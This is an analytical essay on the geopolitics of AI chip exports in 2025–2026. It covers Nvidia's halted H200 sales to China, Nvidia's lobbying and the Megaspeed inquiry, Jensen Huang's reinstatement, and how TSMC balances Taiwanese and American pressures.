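The same story reports, citing two unnamed people, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, equal to two-thirds of all the chips BIS had approved by May. Nvidia cannot have sold many of them, because its licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October came to $2.4 billion. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be some 80,000 chips, which fits reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The rest may have been Nvidia's own stock. In August, Tom's Hardware had put Nvidia's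 holdings of H200s, built largely for Chinese customers, at around 500,000.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that the company was no longer sending licensed data-centre chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Three days later, a company spokesperson confirmed that shipments had stopped even though the licences were still valid.

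Nvidia may have halted the sales for several reasons. Beijing was admitting few chips, so Nvidia was holding a large stock that its customers could not collect. Washington had announced its limits on remote access to chips abroad only the day before, and investigators were asking how Megaspeed had obtained so many chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that Nvidia also created a board committee that day to oversee export controls and national security policy. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". Nvidia might have given up lawful sales to avoid further trouble with its own government. If so, Nvidia made the decision itself, but partly because of political pressure.

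Nvidia could also afford the loss far more easily than in 2025. The table compares China sales of the disputed chip, first the H20 and then the H200 and related chips, with Nvidia's total reported revenue.

| Quarter ending | Sales of the disputed chips to China | Nvidia's total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $44.1 billion | 10.4% |
| July 2025 | None | $46.7 billion | 0% |
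| October 2025 | About $0.05 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.1% |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $115.8 billion | 2.1% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | None | $130 billion | 0% |

In August 2026, Nvidia forecast no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the next quarter, so even the $2.4 billion was more than it expected. It also had better alternatives to selling in China than it had with the H20. The H200 is a standard product that customers in many countries already use, and in a shortage Nvidia can probably sell much of its stock elsewhere, though perhaps at a discount because newer chips are available.

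Nvidia had lost the chance to design a chip for the licensed range, but it could still sell China weaker chips below that range. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits, at list prices totalling over $35 billion. That is more than 14 times what Nvidia earned from its licensed chips in the quarter, although orders can fall through, as the H20 orders did.

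### Three vetoes over one sale

Washington blocked sales in April 2025, Beijing for most of 2026, and Nvidia in November. None of the three could make a sale happen alone. American export law can forbid Nvidia to ship a chip but does not require it to ship one, and neither Nvidia nor Washington could make Chinese officials approve an import.

Washington, Beijing and Nvidia could each veto sales, but they did not lose equally by doing so. When Washington refused a licence, Nvidia bore most of the loss. When Beijing refused an import, China's own internet companies went without chips they wanted, so Beijing needed enough control over them to ignore their complaints. Nvidia refused to sell only when China had shrunk to about 2% of its revenue. Threatening to do so would have put little pressure on either government, since many officials in both capitals wanted fewer sales anyway.

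The two governments also set most of the terms. Washington decided how powerful the chips could be, how many Nvidia could ship, by what route and at what duty. Beijing decided how many could enter China and steered them towards training. Nvidia could set its price only within limits, because a higher price would have made Chinese chips more attractive.

Nvidia took most of the money from the few sales that went through. If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion, the US Treasury received $600 million and Nvidia kept $1.8 billion before its other costs. The Treasury may also have collected duty on the chips in Hong Kong. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a lawful shipment there under the January rule would also have passed through the United States and incurred the duty. In that case, Nvidia would have paid for permission to sell chips that Beijing then kept out.

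Only the American and Chinese governments could change the rules, and each controlled only its own. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. But Washington's willingness to allow the sales had little effect while Beijing withheld its approval and Nvidia was no longer shipping.

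The theory of weaponized interdependence correctly predicts that Washington could cut China off from Nvidia's chips, but it is less good at predicting what Washington could get by offering to restore them. Threatening to withdraw the H200 gave Washington leverage only to the extent that Beijing was willing to let the chips in, and in the autumn of 2026 it was admitting a small part of what Chinese companies wanted. Washington may have more leverage with more powerful chips. The United States still did not allow China to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, but servers containing them were on offer there for more than 20 million yuan each, over three times the price of an H200 server. Beijing, however, has not had to decide whether it would let those processors in.

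## Can Nvidia bend the government that regulates it?

The US government twice lifted its ban on Nvidia's sales to China in 2025, both times after Jensen Huang lobbied the president. These reversals fit poorly with the theory of weaponized interdependence, which depends on firms obeying the state's orders without getting them changed. But in November 2026, Nvidia's directors sought assurances from the same government before they brought Huang back as chief executive.

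### Lobbying, expertise, access and dependence

The most visible way to influence a government is to pay lobbyists, who bring officials and members of Congress arguments, figures and draft amendments. In a 2006 article, Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff described lobbying as a subsidy, because lobbyists mostly do work that sympathetic legislators already want to do but lack the staff for.

Companies also know more than regulators about how chips are designed and used in data centres, so asking Nvidia may be the quickest way for BIS to find out whether a limit is workable. Personal access to Trump matters too, since he made the H20 and H200 export decisions himself.

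The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business would have a privileged position even without these advantages. A government can forbid companies to do things, but in a market economy it cannot easily order them to invest or hire. It has to give them reasons to, because voters blame it for a slump. Lindblom later compared the market to a prison, in which a policy that investors dislike is punished by a fall in investment that nobody has to plan or threaten.

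A government that listens to a company for these reasons has not necessarily done anything wrong. Regulatory capture means a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving it in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). The accuser must say what policy would serve the public, show that the actual policy moved away from it towards the industry's wishes, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the move.

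With AI chips, people disagree about what would serve the public. Huang argues that exports keep foreign customers dependent on American technology and pay for research, according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026), a Reuters story. The argument suits Nvidia but may also be right, since a state can lose a chokepoint by driving customers to build an alternative. Nvidia persuaded any officials who checked the argument and agreed with it, but "capture" better describes what happened to any who accepted it unchecked, or repeated it despite doubts, because they wanted Nvidia's favour.

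The useful evidence is therefore about how officials decided. If Nvidia tells them that Huawei could soon fill the gap in China, they can test Huawei's chips, ask engineers with no financial stake, and hear from the Defense Department. They can also change their minds if Huawei misses its production targets. An official who keeps the same policy regardless of the test results is probably relying on something other than Nvidia's argument.

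### What Nvidia's lobbying achieved

Nvidia spent little on lobbying until recently, disclosing less than $1 million of federal lobbying for 2024 and several times as much for 2025. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes a larger campaign of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the chip industry's sales to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run it. He had long sat on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association and helped direct its lobbying, so other chip companies probably paid part of the cost. Sources told CBS that Teter spoke several times a day with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department contains BIS.

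The amount Nvidia spent is poor evidence of influence, because the company had good reason to spend it even if lobbying rarely worked. Even $10.5 million was about 12 minutes of Nvidia's revenue in the autumn of 2026. In 2025, Nvidia had expected the H20 licence requirement to reduce its sales by $8 billion in a single quarter. If half of that would have been profit, the campaign could pay for itself by raising the chance of recovering one such quarter's lost sales by about 0.25 percentage points.

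It is hard to tell whether Nvidia's campaign against the AI Diffusion Rule made any difference. When the Biden administration announced the rule's worldwide quotas in January 2025, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and praised the first Trump administration's approach. BIS abandoned the rule four months later, but other American companies and several allied governments had also objected, and a new president had his own reasons to drop his predecessor's policy.

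Nvidia has had mixed success in influencing export controls on China. In April 2025, NPR reported that the administration had shelved a plan to restrict the H20 chip after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. Within a week, Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the chip. Huang had more success in July, when he met Trump and the government agreed to issue licences, and again in December with the H200. Both times, though, the government went on to demand a share of the sales.

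Nvidia also fought the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. A month later, BIS required a similar commitment to American customers as a condition of selling the H200 to China. Nvidia ended up with much the same duty, but BIS could relax its rule without Congress, so a company with good access to the administration has reason to prefer the rule to a law.

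### The draft that Nvidia showed its Chinese customers

Around early 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, sent Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, proposed national security conditions for H200 sales to China. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly Tencent and Baidu, and combined their edits. At Kessler's request, he then presented the Chinese companies' position on a call with several US government agencies. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the Republican majority's summary of his testimony on 2 December. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator, made the broader claim that Teter had direct access to shape export control rules before the Commerce Department issued them, according to Lotz and Pantazi (2026) in *Senate panel authorizes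 Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*.

Regulators often consult the companies that will have to follow a rule. But if the industry edits a private draft, instead of commenting on a text that BIS has published for everyone's comments, opponents can't respond to what it proposes.

The Chinese companies could still usefully tell BIS, for example, whether they were able to list everyone who would use the chips remotely, since a licence is useless if no buyer can meet its conditions. But these conditions were meant to stop the buyers from misusing the chips, and the Defense Department had linked Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to the Chinese military.

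Teter also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to sell through two intermediaries, which the committee calls reported front companies. When investigators raised reports that these firms might be smuggling fronts, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. Preventing it was important to the policy, which allowed sales to commercial users in China but banned sales to military ones. An adviser who doubts the purpose of a safeguard may steer officials towards a weaker one, even while giving accurate technical advice.

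The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance's unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted the changes the Chinese companies wanted. The conditions BIS published in January were strict, including laboratory tests and a limit on volume, so the Chinese buyers did not get everything they might have wanted. Investigators could learn much more by comparing the draft, the edits and the final licences. If BIS dropped safeguards that its own staff or the Defense Department wanted, and had no better reason than the buyers' objections, the case for capture would be strong. If BIS only corrected unworkable details, Nvidia did little more than pass on the buyers' objections.

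### The Megaspeed inquiry

Nvidia had less success when it approached BIS about an investigation. Since 2024, the Commerce Department had been examining Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that officials suspect of passing chips to China. Teter testified that in 2025 he learned that Huang and two other Nvidia executives had met a Megaspeed lawyer and Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, about Singapore's own investigation. He understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to find out what was going on. He spoke to Kessler, who directed him to the enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

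Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a compilation of news reports and official statements, dates Nvidia's approach to August 2025. An unnamed Commerce official it cites said that the staff declined to meet Teter and forwarded his emails. Hours later, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". If this is accurate, Nvidia's access to the head of the agency did not let it bypass the investigators.

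US officials have accused Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies, and Jensen Huang has admitted an affair with her. House investigators therefore asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to her. Teter said that one "must consider the possibility". This was his opinion about a motive, and no inquiry had made such a finding by early December 2026.

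Other parts of the government blamed Commerce for moving slowly. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that his department and others had agreed to put Megaspeed on a list of companies that pose national security concerns, but that Commerce "has the pen". He presumably meant the Entity List. Several departments vote on additions to it, but Commerce chairs their committee and publishes the decisions, so it may be able to delay a listing without voting against it. Asked about Lutnick on 16 November, Trump said, "He might have delayed it."

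The Commerce Department says it enforced its rules aggressively, and the delay may have an innocent explanation. According to unnamed sources, Commerce paused its work later in 2025 at the request of the Justice Department, which was running a criminal investigation. Blacklisting a suspect can tip it off and lead it to destroy records. In a joint statement on 17 November 2026, the two departments confirmed that Justice was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, but they announced no charges. Justice has also subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*). It is harder to explain why Singapore said it had received "limited information or assistance" after asking for American help in September 2025.

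A regulator can help a company by doing nothing. As long as Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List, suppliers could sell to it without the licence that a listing would have required. But outsiders can't tell from a delay alone whether officials are protecting a company, deferring to prosecutors or short of staff. Only the officials' internal messages are likely to show the reason.

### Huang's resignation and return

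Huang resigned on 12 November, as members of both parties demanded to know how the affair had affected national security, but he returned within two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Huang resigns |
| 16 November | BIS issues its rule on remote access to chips |
| 17 November | Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, says the board does not intend to reinstate Huang, and Nvidia announces a committee on national security and export controls |
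| 21–22 November | Vice President JD Vance speaks to Huang; Trump publicly calls for his return and joins a board meeting by phone |
| 23 November | Nvidia announces that the board has voted unanimously to reinstate him |
| 1–3 December | Congress questions Huang and Teter |

No law required Nvidia to set up the new committee. According to Nvidia, only independent directors sit on it, and the company began looking for its first chief compliance officer. Export compliance teams report directly to the committee, as Tao and Chi (2026) explain in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*.

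Members of Congress later criticised the old arrangements. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export compliance, and that Teter had then denied it. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, thought Nvidia had probably kept the compliance controls of a company that made chips for video games.

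Zhang Xiaorong, a Beijing analyst, told Tao and Chi that the committee might lead to "self-imposed restrictions". Nvidia's announcement on the same day of a halt to licensed chip sales to China fits that description. The threat of investigation had changed how Nvidia behaved before any official gave it an order.

Huang's allies, including several prominent investors, started lobbying for his return within hours of his resignation. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump asked Vance to talk to Huang, and that Vance worked to get the board assurances that the administration did not see Huang as a national security threat and that he was not facing criminal charges. Trump said he first checked with Todd Blanche, the attorney general, and Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, because he did not want to recommend Huang and then see him indicted.

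*Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that when the board reinstated Huang, Trump cited the attorney general as saying that officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. That statement covered only the evidence against Huang at the time and did not clear Nvidia of breaking export controls. Trump also urged the company to continue its internal investigation of its compliance. The Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened a civil inquiry into Nvidia's disclosures to investors, according to press reports cited in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026).

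### Did the government serve Nvidia?

Much of this looks like a state serving a firm. Trump decided to help Huang despite the concerns of his own security agencies, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026). *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that allies had told Trump that Huang was "too big to fail". Nvidia's shares had dropped sharply and pulled down those of other AI companies. One of the article's sources said Huang had simply let the market and the economy "demand his return". This is close to what Lindblom described, because investors put pressure on the government by selling their shares, whatever Huang's lobbyists did. Nvidia's shares rose about 30% on the day Huang returned.

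But Nvidia's directors had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation, and six days before his return their chairman had told investors that they did not intend to reverse it. Trump then argued with them by phone. *Nvidia's one-man board* (Basu, 2026) quotes him as saying afterwards that they had "decided to do what we wanted them to do". A source told Curi and colleagues that the president was pushing harder than Huang. So Trump served Huang and the shareholders, but he did so by pressing the people legally responsible for running the company.

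Fear for the economy also helped Nvidia less than it might have. The market's alarm may have restored Nvidia's chief executive, but it did not loosen the export controls. Four days after Huang resigned, BIS issued its rule on remote access, which restricted some of Nvidia's customers abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November, during the fall in AI shares, and the administration did not delay it to calm investors.

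Nvidia seems to have needed the government's assurance. No law gives the president a say in who runs the company, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia's board before Jensen Huang's return* that Trump said the board had asked for an assurance about national security. In its own announcement, Nvidia said the board was confident that Huang posed no security risk, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government".

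The directors had personal reasons to ask. Ann Lipton, a specialist in corporate governance, said they could have faced liability for poor oversight if they had not pushed Huang out (Rogelberg, 2026, *Trump's 'assurance' to Nvidia's board over national security*). She thought his return became inevitable once they no longer felt legally vulnerable. Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware, whose law lets shareholders sue directors who knowingly ignore clear warning signs. A president's assurance does not bind a court, but it makes it harder to argue that the directors ignored a danger.

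The assurance alone probably did not bring Huang back. Some directors had wanted him all along, and the others had lost a leading candidate to replace him when Rene Haas, the head of the chip designer Arm, signed a new contract there. But Huang's supporters on the board could hardly have won if the Justice Department had said it might charge him. The government had something close to a veto over the appointment, and the fall in Nvidia's shares gave Trump a strong reason not to use it.

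Trump qualified his promise, saying it rested on "everything we know". Mollman notes in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that Nvidia did not identify the officials who had given the assurances or the information behind them. If investigators found something new, the administration could withdraw its support, and the board would have a much harder time defending its decision to reinstate Huang. He therefore returned more dependent on the president's goodwill than when he left.

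### The president, BIS and Congress

BIS was weaker by the end of November. It announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written BIS's rule on remote access, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen this happen before. The law gives the Commerce Department the power to issue such rules, so BIS still had to issue this one, but officials elsewhere had in effect used its legal authority without relying on its judgement. BIS may have disclosed this to avoid blame for the rule, or the Treasury may have wanted the credit. Meanwhile, the Justice Department had taken the lead on Megaspeed, and Mast had published BIS's confidential licensing records.

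The president gained the most in the short run, because he could settle disputes that his officials could not. Bessent, whose department had helped write the stricter rule, had also called for Nvidia to hire an outside chief executive and make a "dramatic shakeup", but he softened his position on the day the board met. Curi and colleagues report that Trump's intervention strengthened Huang's allies in the administration and left Huang's critics at risk of a backlash from the president. But a company that relied on Trump's support could lose just as much if he changed his mind. Trump also took a risk by vouching for Huang, since any later evidence against Huang would damage the president.

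Congress gained information when the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, rejected the idea that a company's importance should protect it. In his opening statement, he asked whether companies could hold America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He also demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

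The committee then authorised Scott to subpoena Commerce Secretary Lutnick if he failed to testify on 17 December. Scott had originally asked him to appear a week before that, and securing the new date had taken repeated negotiations and help from the White House. Lotz and Pantazi report that no senator audibly opposed the motion, although Republicans controlled the committee and Lutnick served in a Republican cabinet. Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said they were also open to subpoenaing Nvidia's entire board.

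Investigations can turn up things nobody was looking for. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), Republican chairman John Moolenaar says Teter revealed a secret agreement with Beijing over Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company. Moolenaar says Nvidia promised, as a condition of the deal, not to move critical technology to the United States. If his account is correct, China used its approval of a merger to influence where an American company put its technology.

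However, information alone does not change a rule; Congress has to pass a law to do that. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes two provisions that senators proposed in November for the next annual defence bill. One would require chips to have security mechanisms that help detect diversion to countries of concern. The other would ban exports of certain very powerful chips to those countries. A ban in law would stop BIS from licensing the chips it covered and stop a president from offering them to China in a trade deal.

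Nvidia's opponents tried and failed to use the defence bill in 2025. A year later they had more support, including from John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, who backed an investigation of Huang's influence on chip policy. Democrats were also due to take control of both houses in January. Trump could veto a defence bill that contained the provisions, but Congress considers this bill so important that it has passed one every year for more than six decades. He vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

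## Does TSMC's position strengthen the company, Taiwan or the United States?

If Congress bans exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips, the ban will also restrict what TSMC can make for foreign buyers. TSMC is harder to replace than Nvidia, but it must follow both Taiwanese and American rules.

### What TSMC decides for itself

*台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese report on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, gives third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips) of 66.4%. TSMC expected revenue for the year to grow about 44% in dollars. High-performance computing brought in 68% of the quarter's revenue, or about $32 billion, but that category includes processors for personal computers and ordinary servers as well as AI chips. MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records a forecast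 that revenue from AI accelerators alone would grow at a rate in the mid-to-high 50s per cent a year from 2024 to 2029. At 55% a year, that revenue would be about nine times as large in 2029 as in 2024.

Most of this money comes from American companies. Customers headquartered in the United States provided 75% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Chinese customers less than 8%, according to company accounts reproduced by FinancialReports. TSMC would therefore have a lot to lose in a dispute with the US government even if it used no American machines.

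TSMC had raised its prices only modestly. Its gross margin rose to 67.7% in the second quarter, which it attributed mainly to lower costs and fuller factories. It also seems to demand less from its customers than it could in a shortage. At the end of March 2026, it held NT$149.7 billion (about $4.7 billion) in deposits that customers had paid to retain capacity, down from NT$253.5 billion a year earlier. Perhaps it no longer needed deposits to be confident that customers would take their chips. But these deposits are small compared with its investment budget for the year, so TSMC bears most of the risk that demand will fall before its new factories pay for themselves.

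TSMC collects information to reduce this risk. It plans capacity with chip designers and their cloud customers, and 张 reports that it sent its own teams to check construction and power supplies at American data centres. TSMC can compare the plans of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon years before their products appear, which gives it its own version of the panopticon effect.

Customers still wanted much more than TSMC could make. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests. TSMC was also discussing a partnership with Elon Musk's Terafab, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared plant. If Musk agreed, a factory that might have competed with TSMC would depend on TSMC's engineers.

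### Machines that TSMC cannot replace

The governments of TSMC's suppliers can limit the company's freedom because they can stop its production. TSMC needs ASML's lithography machines, and American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply many of the tools that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. These machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturers' engineers. If governments cut off this support, TSMC could run for a while on the parts it has in stock, but its output would fall as machines broke down.

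Washington has used this dependence at TSMC's factory in Nanjing, which makes older kinds of chips. The factory had a standing authorisation to import American tools. The United States withdrew it at the end of 2025 and gave TSMC an annual licence instead. The factory could keep running, but American officials could now set new conditions every year.

### Huawei, in 2020 and 2024

Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer in 2019 and provided about 14% of its revenue. When the United States extended its controls to Huawei's foreign-made chips in May 2020, TSMC stopped accepting new orders from Huawei and made its last shipments before a mid-September deadline.

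TSMC lost less by dropping Huawei than Huawei's share of its sales suggests. Other customers wanted the capacity, and TSMC's revenue rose by 31% in dollars that year. TSMC had little reason to fight for the sale, as in the bargaining example where another customer would pay the same price. It might have resisted harder if Washington had told it to drop Apple, its largest customer at the time.

The second case began in October 2024, when the research company TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits). TSMC told the American government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose chip matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In November, the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. The department did this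 without publishing a rule first, and only later introduced the checks that apply to foundries generally.

A researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching the design. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the American inquiry could end in a penalty of $1 billion or more. A $1 billion fine would equal about two days of TSMC's revenue in the autumn of 2026, so it would not threaten the company. Losing the cooperation of the officials who license its tools would be much more serious.

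*How Semiconductor Firms Navigate Export Controls and Sanctions* (Hiciano, 2024), a thesis on Nvidia and TSMC, argues that export controls work less well when companies do not support them, and that a firm's response depends more on its relations with its regulators than on the state of its supply chain. The Sophgo case somewhat supports the first argument, since an outside laboratory found the die before TSMC did. TSMC may have checked too little, or its customer may simply have lied convincingly.

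### Why TSMC builds in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory on 15 May 2020, the same day as the American rule on Huawei's chips. The timing made many people suspect a bargain, though it does not prove one. TSMC has increased its pledge several times since then:

| Date | Total pledged | What the plan added |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One factory |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | A second factory |
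| April 2024 | $65 billion | A third factory, with up to $6.6 billion in American grants |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three more factories, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | At least four more factories, including packaging |

Production is far behind the pledges. The first factory began high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024, according to NTD's *TSMC Accelerates US Production to Meet AI and High-Performance Computing Demand*. Lapedus reports in *TSMC Posts Results, Invests $100B More In Arizona* that the factory makes 4-nanometre chips and that three more factories and a packaging plant were under construction in July 2026. By October, TSMC had finished the second building and was installing machines, and it expected to start making 3-nanometre chips there in the third quarter of 2027.

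Making chips in Arizona also does not yet give the United States a complete supply chain. Nvidia showed the first Arizona-made wafer of its Blackwell AI chips in October 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC keeps adding packaging capacity in Taiwan. One of its two new plants in the south of the island was already in mass production by July 2026, and the other was about to start, according to Wealth Professional's *Chipmaker's revenue jumps 67.9% on surging AI demand*.

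The $265 billion equals more than four years of TSMC's worldwide investment at its 2026 rate. When an analyst asked for a timetable, Wei replied that it "will depend on the market situation". TSMC can therefore announce a large sum when Washington wants one and slow its spending later if orders weaken. The American government could punish a delay, but it would first have to show that TSMC was stalling rather than responding sensibly to the market.

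Washington and TSMC explain the latest increase differently. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, said in a headline that the Trump administration had secured the investment, and described it as a result of the January 2026 trade and investment deal with Taiwan. Wei thanked the administration but said the factories would support strong demand from American customers. Both explanations are plausible, because TSMC needed more capacity and the deal gave it a reason to build more of it in Arizona.

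Under the deal, the United States agreed to cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and the Taiwanese government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit to help bring over the rest of the chip supply chain. The deal also lets companies that build chip factories in the United States import some chips without paying the American semiconductor tariff. The limit is 2.5 times a factory's planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times its capacity after it opens.

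For example, a planned factory with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month would let its owner import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. A company that wants to keep the larger allowance has to start another factory. This gives Washington some leverage over TSMC's later decisions as well as its first one.

Building abroad reduces TSMC's profits, but a broad tariff could reduce them more. TSMC expects its foreign factories to lower its gross margin by three to four percentage points in later years, which would be about $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion on the third quarter's revenue. If American customers still provided 75% of sales, a 25% tariff on only a fifth of their purchases would cost about as much. The importer would pay the tariff but would probably ask TSMC to share the cost.

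American pressure has limits. In April 2025, after months of reports that Washington wanted TSMC to help run Intel's factories, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that the company was not discussing a joint venture with any other company. That September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, rejected the idea. In January 2026, Lutnick spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and Cheng called that impossible. TSMC and Taiwan offered Washington more factories, but TSMC kept control of them and of the knowledge needed to run them.

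### What Taiwan controls

Taiwan's government owns about 6.4% of TSMC through its National Development Fund, which makes it the largest single shareholder. It also has a representative on the ten-member board that shareholders elected in 2024. Neither the stake nor the seat gives the government control of the company. Investors hold about 20.5% of TSMC's shares through securities that trade in the United States, more than three times the government's stake.

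Taiwan's government earns much more from TSMC in taxes than in dividends. Its share of the dividend for the first quarter of 2026 was about NT$11.6 billion. TSMC's income tax expense for the same quarter was NT$115 billion, and most of that presumably goes to Taiwan, where the company makes most of its chips. If TSMC moved production abroad, some of this tax revenue would eventually move too.

Taiwan's government has more power over TSMC through the law than through its shares in the company. The Ministry of Economic Affairs reviews large investments abroad, so TSMC needs its approval to send billions of dollars to Arizona. In April 2025, Taiwan's legislature strengthened the government's power to refuse investments that could harm national security or the economy. Under a policy called N-1, chipmakers may take abroad only technology at least one generation behind the newest in Taiwan. Later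 in 2025, officials described a stricter version, N-2, with a gap of two generations.

The difference between N-1 and N-2 could affect TSMC's factories in Arizona. TSMC began large-scale production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025 and plans to start its next full generation, A14, in 2028. If the second Arizona factory starts making 3-nanometre chips in 2027, it will be one full generation behind Taiwan. N-1 would allow that, but N-2 might not unless officials counted an improved version of the 2-nanometre process as a separate generation.

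The policy does not seem to have hurt TSMC much so far, since the company starts making each new generation of chips near its research teams in Taiwan anyway. It may even help TSMC resist American demands. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by being unable to concede. If Washington asks for the newest process in Arizona, TSMC can reply that Taiwanese law forbids it. But Washington can then press Taiwan's government, which depends on American weapons and has more reason than TSMC to give in.

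Taiwan also tries to stop the knowledge from leaving with employees. Its National Security Act provides prison sentences of up to 12 years for stealing core technologies for foreign use. In August 2025, prosecutors charged three people, including former TSMC employees, with stealing secrets about the company's 2-nanometre process. The law can deter engineers from copying files, but it is less effective at stopping them from taking their experience to a competitor.

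In June 2025, Taiwan put Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC on its export control list, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them with controlled goods. American rules already prevented TSMC from making Huawei's advanced chips, so the listing changed little for TSMC. It mattered more for the many smaller Taiwanese companies that sell materials and equipment or help build factories.

In September 2025, Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had told it to move its representative office out of the capital, Pretoria. Taiwan suspended the restrictions two days later, after South Africa asked for talks. The episode suggests that Taiwan can use chip exports to pressure a small country, but it offers little evidence about whether Taiwan could do the same to a large one, especially one it expects to come to its defense.

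### Does TSMC protect Taiwan from attack?

Chips may give Taiwan power even if it never refuses a sale. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, in which he argued that the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects the island from China. A war would stop production, so China would lose chips its economy needs. The United States would lose its supply too, which gives it another reason to defend Taiwan and gives China another reason to expect that it will.

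The first half of this argument has probably weakened. China still needs Taiwanese chips for many products, including phones and computers that Chinese factories assemble for foreign brands. But American export controls already keep TSMC from making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, and Beijing is restricting imports of some chips that Washington allows. China would have less to lose in a war if it had already learned to do without these chips.

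Critics of the Arizona project worry that if American companies could get enough chips at home, an American president might be less willing to fight for Taiwan. As in the bargaining models, even a modest second source can weaken a threat. Here, it could make the loss of Taiwan's chips less of a threat to America's supply.

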